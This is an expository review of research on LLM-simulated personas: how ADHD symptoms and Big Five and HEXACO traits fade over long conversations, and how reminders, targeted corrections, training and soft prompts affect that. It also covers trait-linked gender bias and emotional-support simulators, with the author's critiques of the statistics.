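The personas most closely resemble people with low Conscientiousness. Descriptions later in the series mention careless mistakes, unfinished projects and impulsive replies. The results are therefore more informative about Conscientiousness than about Emotionality or Extraversion.

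### Questions that bring the symptoms back

A persona may show fewer symptoms because the conversation has changed topic. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with five models playing students who told a friend about their school day. Each conversation had nine exchanges, and observers rated each block of three separately so that accumulated text would not affect the ratings.

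In the free version, a model playing the friend generated its own open questions. In the scripted version, the student answered nine fixed questions, three each about a lecture, group work and homework. The questions were grouped by situation, and the situations came in random order.

High-symptom students lost 4.0 points out of 36 in free conversation and 0.1 in scripted conversation, while moderate-symptom students lost 2.8 and 0.1. Self-reports from high-symptom students barely changed in either type of conversation. A workplace scenario produced the same pattern.

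The scripted result makes it unlikely that the models had lost the persona. If they had, a question about homework in the seventh exchange wouldn't have produced as many symptoms as one in the first. In free conversation, a student might describe a missed deadline early on and then spend several replies on how a friend reacted to it. Those replies could be in character without showing any inattention, and a real student with ADHD might well give similar ones. Neither experiment had people hold the same conversations, so it isn't known how much of the decline is unrealistic.

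Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that scripted questions like these can also make a conversation less natural and mechanically draw out the behaviour the researchers are measuring.

### Why the questionnaire answers hardly move

A questionnaire resembles the script, since it includes direct questions about attention and restlessness at every checkpoint. The model can answer them using the persona description, which is still in its context. Steady self-reports show that it can still do this late in a conversation, but they provide little evidence about what it writes when it isn't asked about these traits.

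Self-ratings and observer ratings can differ widely. The default simulated students, whose descriptions didn't mention ADHD, rated themselves at 18.2, almost the same as the moderate-symptom students at 18.0. But observers rated the default students' written accounts at only 4.4, compared with 16.6 for the moderate group's.

Self-reports can also look steadier than they are if the model sees its earlier answers. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-statement Big Five questionnaire, both with each statement in a fresh prompt and with all previous statements and answers kept in the conversation. Keeping the history generally made repeated runs more alike. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, for example, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs to 45 per cent of statements without the history and 91 per cent with it. The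 history also changed the personality profiles, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

Sandhan and colleagues then falsified the history so that every earlier answer was the neutral option. The models had originally chosen that option only two or three times in 120. The two GPT models now chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Some of a model's apparent consistency on a long questionnaire may come from copying its earlier answers. These are old models, and the history contained only questionnaire answers, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary conversation affects a profile.

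The students' steady scores can't be explained by the model copying its answers from one checkpoint to the next, because it never saw its previous answers. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave the questionnaire at each checkpoint in a separate copy of the conversation, then continued from the original.

The gap between self-report and behaviour also appears without a long conversation. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction found in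 people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but it had almost no effect on how often the model gave in to the user's opinion (0.03). Larger models were somewhat better at matching the direction of the associations found in humans. Qwen3 235B matched it 82 per cent of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

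Personas sometimes behave in line with their traits. In the refund disputes run by Han, Kwon and Gratch, agreeable buyers gave up far more money than disagreeable ones. Making concessions is close to what "agreeable" means, whereas changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is less directly related to it. A persona instruction may affect mainly the behaviour that is obviously connected to the trait.

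### A pull towards the default character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that when a persona fades in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, the model slips back into its usual manner rather than becoming erratic. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and Michael Scott from *The Office*. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life, and others consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

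The researchers generated each dialogue once, cut it at ten evenly spaced points, and at each point asked every personality test question as if it came next in the dialogue. They did this because running the full test throughout every dialogue would have been very expensive. The test included 44 open-ended Big Five questions, and a separate model scored the answers.

As the dialogues grew longer, the characters' Big Five scores moved away from their reference scores and towards those of the same model with no persona. The change was larger when users asked for recipes and travel plans. The characters' wording also became more like the model's ordinary answers, and by the last round the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41 per cent. The characters became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as the models do by default.

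The ADHD results fit a pull of this kind surprisingly well. Suppose that a persona loses a fraction *λ* of its distance from the default, so that

later score − later default = (1 − *λ*)(first score − first default).

In the working-day conversations, the distance from the default observer rating fell from 16.1 points to 12.2 for high-symptom personas and from 11.8 to 9.0 for moderate-symptom personas. Both declines give a *λ* of about .24. A pull toward the default keeps personas in order but brings them closer together, so random variation can more easily reverse the order of two similar ones. But fewer chances to mention symptoms would produce the same proportional decline. If a quarter of the relevant material disappeared from every conversation, both groups would lose about a quarter of their distance.

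Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, provide evidence that each model has its own manner to return to. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style. After adjusting for topic, they found that conversations by different models started close together and ended in different regions. This also happened when the speakers had no side to defend. When two different models debated, Claude Haiku tended to pull its partner towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. These regions reflect wording as well as anything like personality, so they are only indirect evidence about traits.

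Models can drift even from their default assistant character. Ko and Geiping cite 2026 work by Lu and colleagues, who identified an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity. During long conversations, models move along this axis away from the assistant character, particularly when the user is vulnerable or the topic is the model's own nature. An emotional support conversation could therefore change how a model plays the supporter as well as the seeker.

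### Less attention to the instruction

Another proposed cause is that the persona description, which usually comes at the start, shares the model's attention with more text as the conversation grows. To produce the next word, a language model assigns weights to the earlier pieces of text, called tokens. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so more weight on later text leaves less for the description.

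In a simplified version, let the description have *n* tokens and the conversation *m*, and let each token of the description get *a* times the weight of a conversation token. The description's share of the total is then

*a n* / (*a n* + *m*).

If *n* is 200 and *a* is 3, the share falls from 50 per cent after 600 tokens of conversation to 10 per cent after 5,400. Real models make many such calculations at once, and *a* changes with the subject. A question about losing focus resembles the words in an ADHD description, so it may raise the description's weight again. That could explain why personas still answer questionnaires correctly after their ordinary replies have become bland.

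The best-known evidence comes from Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. They suggested that weakening attention to the original instruction contributes to the drift, and designed a method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the subject of the conversation also made a difference. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, characters handling users' requests still drifted more than those being interviewed. The scripted students kept their symptoms over the same number of exchanges in which the free ones lost theirs.

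### Reminders, repetition and targeted correction

If the description loses influence because it is far back in the conversation, repeating it should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played students with moderate or high ADHD symptoms in 1,200 conversations. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four models rated them for 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

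Some students received their whole persona description again, while others got a two-sentence reminder to follow it. These messages came either at three fixed points or whenever the rating had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

Another group received tailored instructions from a monitoring model. The monitor read the persona description, the last four messages and a list comparing each symptom's current rating with its first one, then wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to change. If the student had stopped seeming restless, for instance, the monitor might tell it to mention fidgeting through the lecture it was describing. Every kind of message applied only to the student's next reply and was then removed from the context.

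| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average rating, first stretch | Average rating, last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder, fixed points | 22% | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Short reminder, after drift | 27% | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Whole description, fixed points | 35% | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Whole description, after drift | 38% | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Behaviour-specific instruction, after drift | 87% | 26.6 | 18.9 |

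Every intervention slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the interventions could begin to work. In the conversations without intervention, roughly 8 of the 20 points had already been lost by then. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific instructions reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61 per cent.

That early drop fits the attention formula, in which the description's share of attention falls fastest at the start. It would also fit a student who uses the most striking examples in the first answer and has less to add later.

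The effect of a message faded quickly. When messages came at fixed points, ratings rose by 0.8 across intervals that included the whole description and fell by 5.2 across intervals that didn't. With the short reminder, ratings fell by 0.6 across intervals that included it and by 4.8 across those that didn't. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the intervals without a message include the steep early drop. In a separate run, five messages gave slightly better results than three.

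Waiting for drift before intervening had no consistent benefit and didn't reduce the number of messages. Students in the reminder group typically drifted far enough to trigger all five possible reminders, while the fixed schedule sent three. A fixed schedule is therefore more sensible unless the monitor is also used to choose the content of the message.

The success of behaviour-specific instructions suggests that the model needs help applying the description to the current subject, as well as having it nearby. In these conversations the friend had instructions to stay on lectures, group work and homework, the same three subjects as in the script that had kept symptoms steady in May, but symptoms still faded. One difference is that the script moved to a new situation every three questions, while a sympathetic friend may keep asking for detail about the same one.

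But the 87 per cent figure needs caution. The monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, so it could improve the score without making the student more convincing overall. It also treated the first stretch as the target, so if the student began as a caricature, the instructions would have preserved it. No people rated these conversations, and the four judges were the same models that played the students. Leins and colleagues also note that the monitored group differed from the others in several ways, including the extra model and the information it received, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

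### Training against inconsistency

All these messages leave the model unchanged. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to stay in character. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses, the responses are scored, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the scores measured how consistent the persona was over a conversation of several turns. Leins and colleagues report that the training reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent.

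With training, nobody has to monitor the conversation or interrupt it with reminders. But training requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models.

Rewarding a model for consistency doesn't necessarily teach it to keep expressing a trait. A student who says he never finishes his homework and later claims to have handed everything in early has contradicted himself. A student who mentions his homework once and then chats pleasantly about lunch shows fewer symptoms without contradicting anything. The ADHD experiments mostly found the second kind of change, so reducing contradictions might leave much of it in place. The reward could also make characters too consistent if every change of mood counts as an inconsistency, because the model may learn to play people whose mood never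 changes.

### Results for Big Five and HEXACO traits

The clearest evidence of drift in the Big Five is that fictional characters' scores move towards the models' default scores. Most of those characters are vivid, and several are villains, so they start far from a polite assistant and have more room to drift. An ordinary bus driver might drift less, or his drift might be harder to notice. In a check of 50 answers, the judge and one of the researchers gave the same Big Five score 62 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 88 per cent of the time. That is good enough for averages over many answers but not for tracking one persona closely.

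In an earlier experiment, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models drift more, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lost less of their assigned characters. Choi, Hong and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret. Most of the agents had no assigned persona. They answered personality questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. GPT-4o changed significantly on all 12 personality scales, which included the Big Five, Llama 3.1 405B on 11, and Llama 3.1 8B on eight.

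Both findings could be right. The larger models in the 2024 experiment invented pasts and feelings for themselves, which became part of the context for their later answers. Smaller models often replied that they were an AI and explained the theme in general terms, which left little to change. A model with an assigned character already has a past, and a larger model may be better at keeping to it. The 2024 pattern also isn't uniform, since both sizes of Qwen 2 kept 11 of the 12 scales steady, and a statistically significant change can be very small.

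Assigning a persona didn't reliably help in that experiment. GPT-4o kept none of the 12 scales steady when it played outgoing, goal-oriented people and three when it played emotionally sensitive ones. Llama 3.1 405B kept six steady with the outgoing personas and one with the sensitive personas.

None of these experiments tracked HEXACO traits through a conversation. Wu and colleagues used HEXACO, but they scored each support conversation only once, after it had ended. They found that Emotionality rose and Extraversion fell. Personas drifting towards the models' default scores should instead become calmer and, in most cases, more outgoing, because the models in the life-story experiment had very low Emotionality and mostly high Extraversion when they answered as themselves.

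Wu and colleagues used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it makes ordinary persona drift an unlikely explanation for the shift. Drift might even have reduced the shift, since a seeker could begin in despair and grow calmer with each reply, partly because the supporter is helping and partly because the model is drifting back to its usual calm tone. Rating the seeker's messages in blocks would show whether Emotionality falls over the conversation. Comparing supporters who help with supporters who only ask neutral questions would show how much of the fall is a response to comfort.

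## How differences in traits change the generated text

A persona's trait scores can stay the same through a whole conversation yet have little effect on what anyone writes. In the third part of their study, Wu and colleagues tested whether trait scores change an emotional support conversation. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B each generated the same conversation twice, with and without the seeker's scores in the prompt.

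### Three days later

For each conversation, the model received a dialogue from ESConv and wrote both sides of a follow-up conversation set three days later. In the version with traits, the prompt also listed the seeker's scores on the six HEXACO dimensions and the six communication styles, with an instruction to use them to guide the supporter's responses. The experiment therefore mostly tests how a supporter adapts to a seeker, rather than how seekers express their own traits.

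Supporters again had eight strategies to choose from. The table shows each strategy's percentage share without the trait scores (before the arrow) and with them (after the arrow).

| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.5 → 27.2 | 27.3 → 33.1 | 12.3 → 12.7 |
| Restatement or paraphrase | 10.6 → 3.6 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 7.6 → 6.5 |
| Reflection of feelings | 11.3 → 11.8 | 18.2 → 21.2 | 18.1 → 18.4 |
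| Self-disclosure | 10.6 → 2.6 | 14.0 → 2.2 | 9.9 → 7.7 |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 21.1 → 29.7 | 17.4 → 19.3 | 18.9 → 21.4 |
| Suggestions | 14.3 → 16.9 | 15.4 → 19.0 | 13.4 → 13.3 |
| Information | 4.9 → 0.8 | 6.8 → 4.5 | 4.3 → 2.5 |
| Other | 10.9 → 8.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.6 → 17.4 |

With the scores, GPT-4o-mini's supporters asked far more questions, gave more reassurance and nearly stopped talking about themselves. Claude's supporters changed in the same direction, mainly by dropping self-disclosure. The strategies that became more common gained a total of about 22 percentage points of use with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Claude and 5 with Llama. Wu and colleagues conclude that traits significantly influence the choice of strategy, though they report no statistical test.

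Their paired example continues the story of the lonely student from the first experiment. Both versions open almost identically, with the student reporting a good phone call with their parents. In the version with scores, seven of the supporter's replies contain a question, such as "How are you feeling about it now?" In the other version, only two do, and the supporter makes more plain statements, such as "I believe you can do it!" The researchers think the questions make the supporter's suggestions more tactful and help the student reflect.

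But it's hard to connect this difference to the student's personality, because asking how the parents responded would suit a student with any set of scores. One of the tactful questions is also poor. The supporter asks whether the student has considered regular video calls with friends, but the student had been planning a Zoom party in pyjamas three days earlier.

### This seeker's scores, or anyone's?

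Wu and colleagues compared prompts that included trait scores with prompts that didn't. They never compared seekers who scored high in Emotionality or Extraversion with seekers who scored low in the same trait, so the experiment can't show how a higher or lower score changes the text. GPT-4o-mini might ask more questions whenever the prompt contains a psychological profile, whatever the scores are.

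When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the HEXACO scores, 27.8 per cent of its strategies were questions, 29.0 per cent were reassurance and 3.4 per cent were self-disclosure, almost the same as with both sets of scores. They attribute the similarity to the strong correlation between the two questionnaires, but the expected pairs of traits and styles correlated at only .40 on average in GPT-4o-mini's ESConv results. A simpler explanation is that any block of scores has much the same effect.

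The comparison with communication styles alone doesn't help, because its figures match those for the combined scores to the hundredth of a percentage point in all eight rows. Two separately generated sets of conversations would almost never match this closely, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The duplicated figures also add up to 101.1 per cent, while the other columns add up to 100 apart from rounding. It is unclear which condition produced GPT-4o-mini's headline numbers.

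Swapping the seekers' scores would be an easy control. If the model received another seeker's profile and questions still rose by eleven points, the rise would have nothing to do with the person asking for help. The researchers could also check whether supporters in the existing conversations used different strategies with the seekers who scored highest and lowest on Emotionality.

Counting the supporter's questions is also odd here because one model wrote both speakers and had all the information, which the researchers acknowledge isn't how real conversations work. The questions weren't needed to obtain information, and a supporter who lacked it might ask different ones.

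### Did readers prefer the version with traits?

Ten undergraduates, all native English speakers, compared 50 pairs of conversations with and without the scores.

| Criterion | With traits better | Tie | Without traits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Consistency | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Comforting | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Identifying the problem | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Overall | 39% | 27% | 34% |

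Wu and colleagues write that the conversations with traits did better on everything except consistency, where the two versions were similar. A simple test suggests almost the opposite. If readers had no real preference, wins and losses should be about equal, and

*z* = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

should usually fall between −2 and 2. Suppose that all ten readers judged all 50 pairs, making 500 judgements. The overall result is then 195 wins and 170 losses, which gives a *z* of 1.3, well within chance. Consistency has 135 wins and 95 losses, for a *z* of 2.6. It looks like a draw only because readers called more than half the pairs a tie.

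Even that result is shaky, because ten opinions about the same pair aren't independent. If readers' judgements of a pair correlated at just .1, the *z* for consistency would fall to about 1.9. Consistency is still the most interesting of the five criteria for the stability of personas, because readers judged whether both speakers kept to their roles and behaved coherently. A follow-up would need more pairs rather than more readers.

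### Words that go with a trait

Experiments that assign traits directly give clearer evidence. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and Cao (2023) created 320 personas, five women and five men for each of the 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits. Each persona completed a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire and wrote an 800-word story about their childhood. The researchers counted different kinds of words in the stories.

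In their stories, extraverted personas used more social and active words, and neurotic personas used more words about negative emotions and mental health. Some of these patterns also appear in human writing. Human readers could identify some traits from the stories with up to 80 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy dropped significantly when they knew an AI had written the stories, perhaps because they stopped treating the details as evidence about a person.

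HEXACO traits should change the text somewhat differently. The examples below show how an athlete with a knee injury might begin a support conversation with a high or low score on each of two traits. The lines are invented, not model output, and follow Lee and Ashton's descriptions of high and low scorers.

| Trait | Opening line |
|---|---|
| High Emotionality | "It's gone again and I keep picturing the operation. Can you stay and talk for a bit?" |
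| Low Emotionality | "It's gone again. I'm not worried, I just want to know how long I'm out." |
| High Extraversion | "I'm out for months, so I'm coaching the juniors. They're brilliant, you should come and watch!" |
| Low Extraversion | "I'm out for months. They asked me to come and watch, but I doubt anyone would miss me." |

The last line could easily come from an outgoing athlete who is miserable about the injury, so a reader can hardly tell low Extraversion from distress in a single conversation. High and low Emotionality are easier to tell apart here because the athletes want different things from the conversation and also feel differently.

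### Setting a trait to 60 out of 100

Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts can shape the personality in a model's writing as well as in its questionnaire answers. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tried to control that personality more finely by setting each Big Five trait to a value from 0 to 100. Their October study used three open models from 2024.

A prompt can state the Big Five scores as text, for example "Extraversion: 60/100". Cho and colleagues instead trained a small network to turn the five scores into 64 "soft prompt" vectors, which go in front of the text like words but don't correspond to any actual words. The training material included 16,000 Reddit comments by users with known Big Five scores and about 30,000 examples from *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), a collection of dialogues in which a speaker has one trait set high or low. The network also learned to make the model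 answer questionnaires in line with the five scores.

The resulting dialogue was less natural, so a second stage of training rewarded replies according to

reward = naturalness − *λ* × distance from the intended personality,

where another model supplied both measurements. A larger *λ* puts more weight on personality.

To test the result, the researchers had two agents with random personalities talk for ten turns on a topic suited to one trait, such as making friends for extraversion or a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Readers picked the speaker with more of that trait and rated how natural the dialogue was. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with naturalness scored from 0 to 100. Cho and colleagues' comparison methods included steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a trait.

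| Method | Correct speaker: people | Correct speaker: models | Naturalness: people | Naturalness: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt | 73.3% | 63.7% | 74.4 | 39.4 |
| Steering vectors | 78.5% | 77.3% | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 75.3% | 67.8 | 43.0 |

Strong traits can make dialogue less believable. Steering vectors made the speakers easy to tell apart but produced text that people found very unnatural. The same trade-off appeared within FATE-5, where doubling *λ* from 1 to 2 raised the model judges' accuracy from 75.3 to 78.7 per cent but lowered naturalness from 43.0 to 32.5.

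The human percentages are less precise than they look because the 59 readers saw only ten dialogues per method, one for each topic. The five-point gap between FATE-5 and a plain prompt equals about half of one dialogue. The model judges rated 100 dialogues per method, so their comparison is more reliable. Their ratings showed a larger gap on Llama 3 8B and also a gap on the other two models.

FATE-5 was far more precise on questionnaires than in dialogue. When the researchers moved one trait from 0 to 100, the questionnaire scores correlated with the setting at .97 to .99, even on inventories not used in training. Readers of the dialogues picked the wrong speaker about a quarter of the time. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because two random settings between 0 and 100 have a 19 per cent chance of differing by less than ten points, and nobody could reliably detect such a small difference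 in ten turns.

Learning to answer questionnaires helped with dialogue. Without that part of the training, the model judges' accuracy fell from 75.3 to 51.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing. So a model's questionnaire answers and its dialogue can share a representation of personality, at least when training deliberately connects them.

### Traits are louder in models than in people

These accuracies become easier to compare with human results after converting them to correlations. If trait scores and readers' impressions both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, the chance that a reader puts two random speakers in the right order is

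½ + arcsin(*r*) / π.

By this formula, 78.7 per cent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about .78, and the 73.3 per cent from a plain prompt to about .67. Correlations were much lower in earlier experiments on real people's writing, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached .29 to .33 with Facebook posts. At that level, a model would put two random people in the right order only about 60 per cent of the time. For the real video conversations in the life-story experiment, the figure would be 52 to 64 per cent, depending on the trait. Those experiments used all of a person's words, and a single category such as social words presumably carries even less information about the speaker.

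The conversion is rough, partly because Cho and colleagues spread the trait settings evenly from 0 to 100. Most people are near the middle of any trait, so two random people are usually more alike than two of these agents. The topics also gave each trait a good chance to appear. Still, the gap is too wide for these factors to explain fully. When a model is instructed to be extraverted, little else influences what it writes, while an extraverted person may also be tired, busy or distracted.

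Novelists and game designers may welcome such exaggeration, but in a simulated survey or a training exercise for counsellors, it could teach people to expect personality to be much more visible than it is.

### Emotional personas and gender stereotypes

Changing a trait can also change unrelated parts of the text. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short work documents as people in India, such as an engineer's blueprint or a nurse's report. The prompts varied the writer's gender and set one trait high or low, chosen from the six HEXACO traits and three "dark" traits, such as psychopathy.

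The researchers measured stereotypes by converting each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated

bias = similarity to male stereotypes − similarity to female stereotypes,

where the male stereotypes came from words such as "decisive" and the female ones from words such as "caregiver". Each document's score was that of its most extreme sentence.

Emotionality and Openness moved the text towards female stereotypes. Extraversion had no significant effect. Agreeableness, Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness moved it towards male stereotypes. This is surprising because "cooperative" and "empathetic" count as female on this measure, and it contradicts the paper's summary, in which kinder traits reduce the male slant.

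The main results give only one effect per trait, without separating high from low. If that effect averages the two, it can't show how more or less of a trait changes the text. For example, if high Extraversion shifted the text strongly in one direction and low Extraversion shifted it equally far in the other, the average would be zero.

Gender can affect the trait itself, as in two documents that the very small Gemma 3 1B wrote as engineers with high Emotionality. The woman's document is full of danger, with "A shiver ran through Priya" as she studies the plans and a knot of anxiety in her chest. The man's describes the fire in his soul and calls his building "a testament to my genius". Only the woman's document is high in Emotionality as HEXACO defines it. The man's is emotional in the everyday sense but contains no fear, worry or wish for comfort, and a careful reader would probably score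 its author as low in Honesty-Humility.

In a police report written by a DeepSeek model, the officer's hands tremble, she feels a pang of empathy for a victim's wife, and she wishes someone would tell her she is doing okay. The paper presents this as a failed attempt at narcissism. But the text matches the high-Emotionality instructions almost phrase by phrase, so it seems more likely that the report was mislabelled, and it may be a better example of high Emotionality.

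### A change of tone in both directions

Feng and colleagues gave three models personas with one HEXACO trait set either high or low. The models then continued the openings of Wikipedia-style sentences about people and groups, and a program called VADER scored how positive their words were, from −1 to 1.

Many traits produced a V-shaped pattern, in which both the high and the low persona wrote more positively than the model did without a persona. Agreeableness was the main exception, where the tone more often grew steadily warmer from low to high. The V-shaped pattern can make results from experiments like Wu and colleagues' misleading. Comparing only "high" with "no persona" would suggest that the trait makes text more positive, when having any persona has that effect.

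The researchers also measured the gap between groups, meaning the average difference between every pair. If the text about three groups scores .2, .3 and .5, the differences are .1, .2 and .3, and the gap is .2. A persona that adds .1 to all three scores makes the text sound kinder without changing the gap, which is roughly what happened. Only a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject showed a statistically clear change in the gap, and about seven would do so by chance.

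Most of the clear increases occurred when the persona specified Emotionality. In GPT-4o-mini, the gap between religions rose from .08 without a persona to .18 with high Emotionality. But it also rose to .16 with low Emotionality, so bias didn't simply increase with Emotionality. The finding about tone is much more reliable than the finding about the gap, because when another model rescored a sample of the texts, its scores matched VADER's on the direction of change 76 per cent of the time for tone but only 54 per cent for the gap.

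Low Honesty-Humility had the worst effect in a separate test of stereotyping. The models answered questions such as which of two people was the secretary, or which had probably committed a crime, without enough information to know, so the right answer was always "unknown". With this trait, Llama 3.1 8B's average bias reached 54.5, the highest for any persona, on a scale where 100 means always choosing the stereotype.

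### Help-seekers who all sound alike

All these experiments used short descriptions of traits. Support conversations are harder for a model, because the simulated seeker has to stay in character while a sympathetic partner tries to help. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, from January 2026, reports that simulated seekers stay wordy and cooperative whatever profile they receive.

The profiles covered nine features of how a person seeks help, including how much they resist advice, how much they reveal about themselves and how long their messages are. These aren't HEXACO traits, though resistance to advice partly resembles low Agreeableness. Models played each seeker in a conversation with GPT-5-mini. The researchers then labelled the same nine features from the seeker's messages, partly with a model, and compared the labels with the profile.

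The match was measured with macro F1, which is 1 when every label is right and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Without special training, GPT-5 averaged .32 across the nine features and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged .43. On psychological features such as resistance, models without this training scored only around .2.

That is about as low as a model would score by ignoring the profile. Suppose a third of seekers should show low resistance, a third medium and a third high, and the model makes everybody cooperative. It finds all the low-resistance seekers, but only a third of those it portrays that way should be. F1 for that level is

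2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = .5,

and for the other two levels it is 0, so the average is .17.

The researchers trained their own simulator on 8,868 Reddit conversations, with separate components that specialised in different kinds of seeker. It averaged .55 overall and above .4 on the hardest features, which is an improvement, but it still got many features wrong. The labels were also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with one another only 57 per cent of the time on the psychological features.

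The older simulators' seekers were also oddly cheerful. On VADER's sentiment scale, which runs from −1 to 1, their messages averaged above .7, while the new simulator's averaged −.05. Words such as "thanks" and "great" count as positive, so part of the difference may be politeness rather than happiness. The researchers also point out that the older simulators' scores varied less, but that was bound to happen because scores on this scale with an average of .7 can't have a variance above 1 − .7², or .51.

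Cheerful wording is compatible with the high Emotionality that Wu and colleagues found in their seekers after the conversation, because someone who asks for comfort and gratefully accepts it sounds both positive and dependent. But if most simulated seekers do this, a self-reliant persona is unlikely to sound different from an anxious one.

Supporters also got lower ratings when seekers were difficult. Two clinical psychology graduate students rated 60 conversations from 1 to 5. Supporters scored 1.6 points lower for their suggestions and 1.9 points lower for informativeness with the new simulator than with one of the cooperative ones. They kept apologising to resistant seekers, and they kept asking withdrawn seekers questions when they might have done better to acknowledge their feelings. Adding trait scores to the prompt made GPT-4o-mini's supporters ask more questions on average, but Wu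 and colleagues' results don't show whether they asked fewer questions of seekers who hate them.
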